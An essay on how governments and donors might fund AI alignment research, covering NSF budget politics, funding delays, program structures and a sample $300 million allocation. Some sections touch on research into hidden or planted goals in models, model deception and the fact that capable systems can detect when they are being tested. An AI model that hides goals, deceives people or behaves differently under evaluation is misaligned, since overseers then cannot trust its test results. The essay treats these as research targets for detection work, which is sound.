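The President could veto any of this, and Democrats lack the two-thirds majorities needed to override him. Their best leverage is that the bill that funds NSF also funds programs he wants, including the FBI and the program to return astronauts to the Moon (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*). But signing the bill would not oblige the administration to spend NSF's money promptly.

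### From idea to award

A new federal program usually takes two to three years to go from idea to first award. The budget process takes about 18 months of this. The agency then needs several months to publish a call and receive proposals, and about six more to review them. If an official identified a problem in April 2026, a team might start work on it in the second half of 2028. A stopgap funding law could delay the start further.

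An existing program can be faster than a new one. A researcher who applies just before its deadline may have an answer in six months, but the wait may be about 18 months for someone who has just missed it. AI Forge used money that DARPA already had, but it had no publicly recorded awards 16 months after the White House called for the program.

In autumn 2026 Google released four models in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026). Even if only one important model appeared every two months, a project that took 30 months to win funding would begin 15 models after the one that inspired it.

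This delay can ruin a proposal to explain one model's odd behavior, because the developer may have fixed the behavior or withdrawn the model by the time the team gets its grant. The delay does little harm to a mathematician who wants to know when an explanation of a neural network counts as correct, since that question will still be useful three years later. Agencies could save many of the proposals tied to one model by letting applicants describe the behavior they want to study and choose the model when the money arrives.

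### When stopping is a virtue

A funder that never ends programs has little money for new problems. DARPA was probably right to drop much of its work on expert systems in the late 1980s, and ARIA was right to cancel an award for abilities that companies were about to build. In a young field such as alignment, where most theories will turn out to be wrong, guaranteed funding could keep researchers working on a wrong one for a decade.

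When a program stops, its trained people also take other jobs, and few return when funding resumes. In biomedical research, institutions have cut staff and admitted fewer graduate students after two years of disrupted grants, according to AAMC's *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026). Alignment researchers can leave even more easily, because AI companies pay far more than universities. Some would continue similar work there, but they might not be free to publish it.

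An unfashionable line of research can also turn out to be right. In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research began funding a small group led by Geoffrey Hinton to work on neural networks, which most AI researchers then considered a dead end. Less than a decade later, members of that group led the revival of neural networks. People remember such cases and forget the unfashionable research that deserved to end, so this example justifies continuing to fund a few small unfashionable projects rather than preserving everything.

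A funder deciding whether to close a research group can compare the savings with the expected cost of rebuilding it. Suppose a group costs $1 million a year, and rebuilding it would cost $4 million in training and lost time. Closing it for two years saves $2 million, which is worthwhile only if the chance of needing the group again is below 50%. If two senior researchers could preserve its methods for $400,000 a year, or $800,000 over the two years, keeping them is better than closing the group completely when the chance of needing it again is above 20%.

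NSF recently canceled many grants because of their subject and withheld money from whole fields without judging individual projects, so the argument for stopping failed research does little to justify its cuts. Heilmeier at least asked researchers what their work would achieve. A proposed rule would let political appointees choose grants. Kovac reports that Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, defends the rule by arguing that fewer proposals now aim for groundbreaking ideas. That could be a reason to give expert program managers more freedom, as ARPA-E does, but political appointees have no particular ability to recognize good ideas in alignment.

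### Four ways to protect a research line

Suppose a line of research has one funder, with a 20% chance each year of dropping it. The chance that the funding lasts five years is 0.8^5, or about 33%. Now suppose it has two independent funders, each with the same 20% chance of dropping it and each able to support it alone, and that the researchers take no more than a year to replace a funder they lose. The funding then ends only if both funders drop it in the same year. The chance of that is 4% a year, so the chance that the funding lasts five years is about 82%.

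NSF and DARPA could both cut funding for the same research at once, because the Office of Management and Budget reviews both budgets and one President can change both agencies' priorities. Funding from the UK's Alignment Project or a private donor therefore adds more protection than funding from another federal agency. But alignment donors talk to one another and may all lose interest at the same time, as many did with abstract theory after about 2020.

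NSF used to pay for many grants in yearly installments, each of which depended on a later budget. It now pays for most new grants in full at the start and is also paying off the remaining installments on older ones, according to *美国NSF发放新拨款数量40年来最少* (文, 2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the journal Nature. This protects funded researchers from later budget cuts but greatly reduces the number of new grants during the transition.

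For example, an agency with $10 million a year might support ten five-year grants, each costing $1 million a year. Each year two end and two new ones replace them. If the agency then has to pay for new grants in full up front, it has only $2 million left after that year's installments, which is not enough for a single $5 million grant. Once the old grants have ended, it can again start two a year. Congress restricted a similar policy at NIH in fiscal 2026, and the administration has proposed it again for 2027, according to Harvard's *President Trump Releases FY27 Budget Request* (2026).

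Researchers draw on a grant as they spend it, and the government can terminate the grant before they have received all the money, even if it committed the full amount up front. At the end of fiscal 2025, NSF's main research account had $13.7 billion in unpaid commitments, nearly two years of appropriations. Full funding up front helps protect a project from budget cuts, but it offers much less protection against a hostile administration. It also makes it harder for a manager to move money away from a failing project.

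The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorized $17.8 billion for NSF in fiscal 2026, about twice what Congress provided. The Act did more for the technology directorate it established, whose budget grew by 46% between 2024 and 2026 while the older directorates shrank, but the President has requested a 43% cut to it for 2027. No law establishes the social sciences directorate, and the administration plans to close it. Writing an alignment program into law would therefore make it harder to abolish but would not guarantee its funding.

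A private donor can give a team a bridge grant that pays it for 6 to 12 months while it looks for another funder. In 2025 the Spencer Foundation and several partners offered up to $25,000 each to education researchers whose NSF grants had ended. That is enough to finish a paper or keep a student for a few months, but not to run a laboratory. Alignment donors could afford more because the field is small. If a doctoral student costs $100,000 a year, supporting 100 of them would cost $10 million a year, less than 2% of what the main private donors gave to AI safety in 2025.

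Bridge grants work best when donors arrange them before a crisis, since a good student may accept another job within weeks. Donors should set an end date and decide in advance what would justify more money, or a grant could become permanent support for work that other funders had good reason to drop. Officials may also cut alignment research first because they expect donors to replace the money.

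## Which structure suits which alignment problem

No single way of funding research has worked on every kind of computing problem, so a funder should study the problem before choosing a program manager, a prize or a new institute. Policymakers may instead choose a method at random, or because it is familiar or fashionable, according to the Center for Global Development's *The Atlas of Innovation*. This online tool recommends one of more than a dozen funding methods based on how clearly a funder can state the problem, describe a solution in advance and identify the best team. NASA, for example, once hired a single company to build a rocket, but later held open competitions with fixed payments for milestones, which helped new companies such as SpaceX.

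The Atlas's questions also apply to alignment, but they leave out two unusual features of the field: private companies own the strongest models, and some safety research also makes AI more capable.

### Five questions to ask of a problem

1. Can anyone check success? If a score exists and is hard to cheat, a shared test or prize lets the funder pay for results without knowing who will get them. If experts can recognize progress but cannot turn it into a number, a program manager can judge it. If experts disagree about what success means, the funder should make small open grants and pay skeptics to look for errors.
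2. Is there a research community? A competition needs several capable teams, and peer review needs reviewers with no stake in the result. If only a few people work on a problem, the first money should train students and recruit researchers from nearby fields.
3. Does the work need the strongest private models? If open models are good enough, a shared facility can support the work without any company's permission. Otherwise the funder needs an agreement on access and publication before it makes any awards.
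4. How long will it take? A short contract suits a job that a team can finish in a year. Work that takes five years or more needs at least two independent funders, because one of them may drop it.
5. Could it speed up capabilities? If so, a grant may displace company money and bring dangerous systems closer, so public money should go to finding out when a method fails.

The first question matters most for choosing a structure, and the answer to the last can rule out public funding altogether. The table applies all five questions to alignment problems. Its times and risks are rough judgments.

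| Problem | Can anyone check success? | Research community | Strongest private models needed? | Time | Risk of speeding up capabilities | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal interpretability of large models | Partly | Well established | Not to develop methods | 2–5 years | Moderate | Program managers and a shared facility |
| Detecting hidden goals | Yes, if planted | Small | For the final tests | 1–3 years | Low | Shared tests on secret models |
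| Checking AI work that exceeds human expertise | Only where someone knows the answer | Small, much of it in companies | Yes | 3–5 years | High | Joint program with companies |
| Theory of agents and goals | Rarely | Very small | No | 5 years or more | Low | Open grants |
| Science of testing | Yes, after release | Scattered | Yes | 3–5 years, then upkeep | Low | Independent full-time team working with NIST |

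### Causal interpretability of large models

Researchers can show what causes some of a model's behavior, but not most of it. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers reported that their method for tracing a model's internal steps satisfactorily explained its behavior on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The same year, a team at Google DeepMind made sparse autoencoders a lower priority after a much simpler method did better at detecting harmful requests. In June 2026 DARPA still described the task as moving from "academic proofs-of-concept" to tools that operators can rely on.

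This problem suits program managers because it has a clear purpose and several competing methods, and because success can be partly measured by how well teams predict the effects of changes inside a model. A shared facility would let them test their predictions on large open models. The work could speed up AI development somewhat, since an engineer who understands a model can improve it. DARPA also hopes to use causal methods to extract new scientific ideas from models.

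DARPA's Explainable AI program is the strongest warning against this choice. It did little to test whether explanations were true, and it studied systems that large language models soon overtook. A new program should score teams on their predictions and require them to repeat their best result every year on a recent open model.

### Detecting hidden goals

By 2026 researchers could find some goals that had been deliberately planted in a model, but AuditBench showed that success depended heavily on how the model was trained. Nobody knows how well the same tools would find a goal that arose by itself.

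In 2026, Schmidt Sciences asked researchers for ways to detect when a model knowingly misleads people. Grants range from $300,000 to $1 million over one to three years, according to its *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)*. The announcement, *New RFP on Interpretability from Schmidt Sciences*, says the methods should outperform simpler ones that do not use the model's parameters. That is a good rule for any funder, since there is little reason to pay for complicated methods of examining a model's internals if asking it questions works as well. Schmidt Sciences may invest much more if the pilot shows progress.

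A yearly shared test could apply the same rule to every team. The organizers would keep the test models secret and vary how they planted goals in them. At the end, companies could run the best detectors on their own private models, so outsiders would not need access to those models at the start.

TrojAI did most of this, and detectors with perfect scores still worked less well than their scores suggested. The organizers of a new test should therefore pay a separate group to design flaws that the leading detectors miss. They should make the test harder when a detector scores perfectly, and officials should not use a perfect score to approve a model.

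### Checking AI work that exceeds human expertise

People can check work they do not fully understand by having two AI systems argue about it. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about a story that the human judges could not read. The judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help.

The advantage may not last as the gap in ability grows. In 2025, Joshua Engels and colleagues estimated how often a weaker AI could successfully supervise one rated 400 Elo points higher, a gap that in chess gives the stronger player about 91% of the points. Their estimates were 52% for a debate game and at most 14% for three other games. DARPA wants AI systems that do research to produce "traceable evidence packages", which would combine uncertain human and AI judgments and identify errors in the work.

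Researchers can test a method for checking models by giving nonexperts a task that experts grade afterward. They need the strongest models for this, because a method that works on a weak model may fail on a better one. They also need to be careful about advancing capabilities, because a reliable automatic judge can be used to train the next model as well as check the current one. Companies therefore have a strong incentive to build such judges. A joint program should leave that to them and fund studies of when judges fail, with officials choosing the questions and companies providing the models.

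Such a program could backfire if the companies cut their own research, as Sematech's members did. An AI company should therefore have to report its current spending on the subject before it joins, and keep spending at least that much afterward. Theorists who study debate do not need private models, so ordinary grants would suit them better.

### The theory of agents and goals

Theorists have some precise results about agents, which are systems that pursue goals. In 2025 Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved that an agent that can reach a wide range of many-step goals must have learned a model of its surroundings. Someone who observes enough of its choices can reconstruct that model. A year earlier, Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed measuring how goal-directed a system is by how well one can predict its actions from a goal. Neither result gives inspectors a practical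 way to find an unknown goal in a large language model.

Open grants are the best choice because nobody can yet set a useful deadline or score for this work. The grants should last about five years, with the money committed at the start, and should come from funders in more than one country. The work needs hardly any computing, so a small program could support many people.

The main reason to doubt this choice is that the broad call for NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program attracted established work on robots and vehicles. A funder seeking theory should state its questions narrowly and recruit reviewers from mathematics and theoretical computer science.

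The UK's Alignment Project gives some idea of how much money the wider field could use. The AI Security Institute shortlisted 101 proposals in the first round and funded 60. At the average grant of £450,000, funding the other 41 would have cost about £18 million. That suggests a modest shortage of money for good proposals. But the institute may have kept the shortlist short to suit its budget, in which case the shortage is larger.

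### The science of testing

Tests of AI systems are often poor measurements. Andrew Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 tests of language models in 2025 and found that only 16% used statistical methods to compare the models. DARPA says in its June 2026 agenda that results from current tests of AI agents "do not credibly predict real-world performance", partly because capable systems can detect when they are being tested. DARPA asks for tests that disrupt an agent's surroundings without warning, and for ways to estimate the risk of rare disasters.

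Rare failures are hard to measure even when a model behaves naturally. If a model passes n independent tests without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. A model that just met this standard could still fail 100 times a day if it did a million tasks daily.

Better testing requires engineers and statisticians who stay for years and keep updating the tests. Students leave university groups too soon for this, and NIST's center may lack the staff. An independent full-time team could build the tests, and NIST could run them. Companies would have to share records of failures that occur after release, because without them nobody can tell whether a test predicts anything.

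The greatest danger is that a team paid by milestones would produce impressive demonstrations, as Martin Marietta did with the Autonomous Land Vehicle. The funder should pay the team for predicting how often released models will fail, and let someone else choose the models.

### Proposals for a federal program

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes expanding NIST's AI center into one called CAISI+. It would need secure computers and specialist staff, and would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run, or $356 million to $740 million over the first three years. In June 2026, the House science committee took a step toward this by approving Representative Jay Obernolte's bill to write the existing center into law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by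 House Science* (2026) reports that lawmakers want to authorize funding for the center.

CAISI+ would suit the science of testing. But much of its work would be measuring dangerous capabilities and giving the President emergency assessments, and staff could easily put those duties ahead of slower alignment research. The National Research Council's warning from the 1990s also applies. If one center did everything, a hostile administration could do great damage by closing it.

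*Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, proposes spreading the work among several agencies. A consortium of government, companies and universities would offer fast grants and prizes, and an NSF fellowship would train young researchers, who would also help run the grants. The fellowship would relieve the shortage of administrators, but young fellows would be poorly placed to overrule famous scientists, which a good program manager sometimes has to do.

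In 2025 the Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* suggested that agencies also favor interpretable AI when they buy systems. Government demand could lead companies to spend a lot more on interpretability. But until someone can test whether an explanation is true, the policy may reward sellers whose explanations merely sound convincing.

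Some writers want a crash program like the Manhattan Project, but their plans differ greatly. An opinion piece in the Las Vegas Review-Journal proposes paying for many unconventional approaches to alignment at once. Samuel Hammond's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, proposes that the government spend several billion dollars, partly to train models larger than companies could justify commercially, so that researchers could study their abilities years in advance.

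Advance notice would be valuable, but of the proposals here, Hammond's plan has the highest risk of speeding up capabilities. It also assumes that the government could easily outspend the companies. He put the cost of training GPT-4 at no more than $200 million, which is about what Anthropic spent on computing every four days in the first half of 2026.

The Manhattan Project is a weak precedent for alignment research because physicists had discovered fission before it began. A Lawfare article on a proposed national program to build advanced AI treats the Apollo program as a better model because Apollo was broader. But Apollo's engineers had a scientific basis for reaching the Moon, and nobody has a comparable one for finding hidden goals in AI systems.

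### Focused research organizations and X-Labs

A focused research organization is a nonprofit with a full-time team that operates for a limited time. It builds something specific, such as a dataset or a tool, that does not advance academic careers and that companies cannot profit from. Adam Marblestone and Sam Rodriques proposed the idea for federal agencies in 2020, but private donors tried it first. Convergent Research, a nonprofit, has since launched ten such organizations with hundreds of millions of dollars.

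The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling Team Science is the Important Experiment We Need* reports that these organizations' early results include a 27-fold reduction in the cost of studying proteins in bulk and the largest map yet of which drugs act on which biological targets. Daniel Correa, who wrote the essay, runs the federation and helped to promote the model in 2020. He admits that some future organizations will fail. His examples show that the model can work, but not whether the same money spent on university grants would have achieved less.

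Caleb Watney's *How X-Labs Can Unleash AI-Driven Scientific Breakthroughs*, published by the Institute for Progress, proposes extending federal funding to several kinds of independent institute. The proposal influenced NSF's X-Labs initiative, but the two differ in ways that matter for alignment.

| | Watney's proposal | NSF's X-Labs |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 25 labs | $1.5 billion over ten years |
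| First stage | Optional planning grants of $1–3 million over two years | $1.5 million for nine months |
| Main award | $10–50 million a year for seven years | $10–50 million a year for two to three years |
| Who chooses the subject | The lab, in some awards | NSF |
| Renewal | At most 70% of labs | Not announced |

Watney's plan would cost $1.75 billion to $8.75 billion over seven years. One kind of award would let scientists choose their own questions. Another would pay independent groups to find and fund ideas that most experts don't yet accept, and this kind could suit disputed alignment theories.

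According to its launch announcement, NSF pays its X-Labs for reaching milestones and wants them to produce technology that private investors will support. A team that builds testing tools might meet that requirement, but a group of theorists could not. Rodriques told the Federation of American Scientists that independent labs range from focused teams with milestones to more exploratory ones, and NSF's terms favor the focused kind.

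The five topics NSF chose for 2026 cover scientific instruments, quantum systems, AI for physical systems, biological sequences and the physical limits of computing. None is alignment, but NSF asked the public in September for further topics, so alignment researchers could propose the science of testing.

The economist Pierre Azoulay, who has studied the ARPA model, criticized X-Labs in *Science*. Pacheco-Torgal (2026) summarizes the argument on his blog. Azoulay accepts that grants are bureaucratic and cautious, but thinks large institutes would create their own bureaucracies and concentrate power. Grants let scientists move between universities, seek money from several sources and train graduate students.

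His point about students matters most for alignment. A lab that hired 25 experienced researchers would take 2% of the estimated 1,250 in the field, and some of them would otherwise have been teaching. An alignment X-Lab should therefore take doctoral students from several universities. Short awards reduce the risk that a lab will continue after it has stopped being useful, but they give it less time to do difficult work.

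Neal Lane, a former NSF director, told Physics World (*National Science Foundation’s X-Labs initiative draws fire as ‘terrible idea’*) that the administration was cutting basic research to pay for an experiment. Correa replies that the money comes from the technology directorate's own budget and amounts to about 2% of NSF's. But van Deelen reports that the fiscal 2026 budget contained no money for X-Labs and that NSF expanded the program and launched it early. Both accounts may be true, but neither shows what the directorate would otherwise have funded. Congress could end the argument by giving X-Labs a separate appropriation.

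### An international laboratory

Several researchers have proposed an international laboratory for AI safety, often comparing it to CERN, the European physics laboratory. In 2023 Lewis Ho and colleagues described an "AI Safety Project" that would give leading scientists large computers and access to advanced models. They warned that it might draw safety researchers away from the companies building those models, and that these companies might refuse access for security reasons.

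Ho and colleagues did not estimate the cost. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, estimates that a broader European "CERN for AI" would cost roughly €30 to €35 billion over three years. That laboratory would also build advanced models, which accounts for most of the price and creates the same risk as Hammond's plan. A laboratory that only examined existing models could cost far less.

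An international laboratory would be hard for any one government to close, which would protect long-term research. But creating one would take time. CERN's founders signed its convention in 1953, and its first accelerator began operating in 1957. Governments could start sooner by adding money to the UK's Alignment Project, which already has Canadian and Australian partners.

### Dividing $300 million over three years

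Suppose Congress or a group of donors provided $300 million for alignment research over three years. If it were all spent on staff at $250,000 a year each, it would employ 400 people, almost a third of the field. A funder could not find that many experienced researchers without hiring them away from similar work, so much of the money should go to computing, students and people from other fields.

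| Part | Amount | What it pays for | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program managers | $90 million | Five managers with $18 million each | End a manager's program after 18 months if no team beats the simplest existing method on a test set by outsiders |
| Open grants | $70 million | 100 grants averaging $700,000, in two rounds | Cancel the second round if skeptics find that most projects have not made their questions more precise |
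| Shared facility | $60 million | Large open models, machines for retraining them, and engineers | Give up the retraining machines after a year if outside teams use less than half their time |
| Shared tests | $35 million | A full-time testing team, secret models and small prizes | Retire a test when its scores stop predicting results on flaws planted in new ways |
| Reserve | $45 million | Unexpected problems and larger versions of successful projects | Spend nothing in the first year, and use what remains after 30 months for bridge grants |

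Managers get the most money because interpretability and the detection of hidden goals have enough competing methods to occupy several managers. Five managers with different theories are less likely to all fail than a single manager with $90 million is to fail. At least one manager should work with companies on checking AI work that exceeds human expertise. The stopping rule may end a program whose idea needed more time, so its manager should be able to request enough money from the reserve to keep two or three people working.

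The funder should not cancel individual open grants for slow progress, because a five-year grant is meant to let someone work on a question that may take a long time to answer. The funder would decide on the second round after two years. By then a good project should at least have produced a definition or conjecture that a critic can challenge.

The facility would cost $57 million at the prices given earlier, and the other $3 million could pay for negotiating access to private models. Giving up the retraining machines after a year would save $27 million. The managers' teams would probably be the main users at first, so a facility without managers could go half unused.

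A testing team of 25 people would cost about $19 million over three years, leaving $16 million for prizes, models with planted flaws, and computing for entrants. The tests get less funding than the other research because their main cost is expert time, and a larger budget would not produce many more experts in one year.

The reserve is 15% of the total because this plan, like Strategic Computing, may leave out something important. It would also receive any money that the stopping rules release. Congress would have to let NSF keep the reserve for longer than the usual two years. Donors could hold it more easily.

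### When the split should change

The division above assumes that people do most of the research and can recognize at least some progress. The table shows, in millions of dollars, how the division might change if either assumption failed.

| Part | Original plan | AI does most of the research | Nobody can define progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program managers | 90 | 60 | 35 |
| Open grants | 70 | 35 | 110 |
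| Shared facility | 60 | 110 | 20 |
| Shared tests | 35 | 55 | 15 |
| Reserve | 45 | 40 | 120 |

If AI systems did most of the research, it would be limited mainly by computing and reliable checking. An extra $50 million for the facility would rent about 630 more GPUs for three years at $3 per GPU-hour. Checking could be the tighter limit. If AI systems produced 10,000 alignment results a year and an expert needed 20 hours to check each one, checking them all would take about 110 full-time experts. Shared tests would have to filter out most of the bad results before anyone read them.

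The AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* describes a more ambitious version, in which the United States builds a lead of at least a year in AI and then uses that time for automated alignment research. A year would probably be too short to develop trustworthy tests of that research from scratch, so a government that favors this plan should fund the tests now.

A funder should test a company's claim that its AI can do research before changing how it divides its money. It could give AI systems and human teams the same alignment studies, with results that the organizers know but have not published. Once the AI systems do as well for the same cost, the funder can start to change the split. Even then, companies would have far more computing than a public program, so the program should concentrate on checking their results.

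If nobody could say what progress would look like, a shared test would measure the wrong thing and a manager would tend to favor people with similar opinions. Most of the research money should then go to open grants for people who define the problem in incompatible ways. The facility could operate without its retraining machines, and two managers could continue with the questions that have measurable answers.

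The reserve would be the largest part, because a funder that does not yet know which research to fund should keep money for later. Waiting has a downside if dangerous systems arrive within three years, so the funder should release the money as soon as critics from competing schools agree on a result that would change their minds, even if they still disagree about whether anyone will find it.
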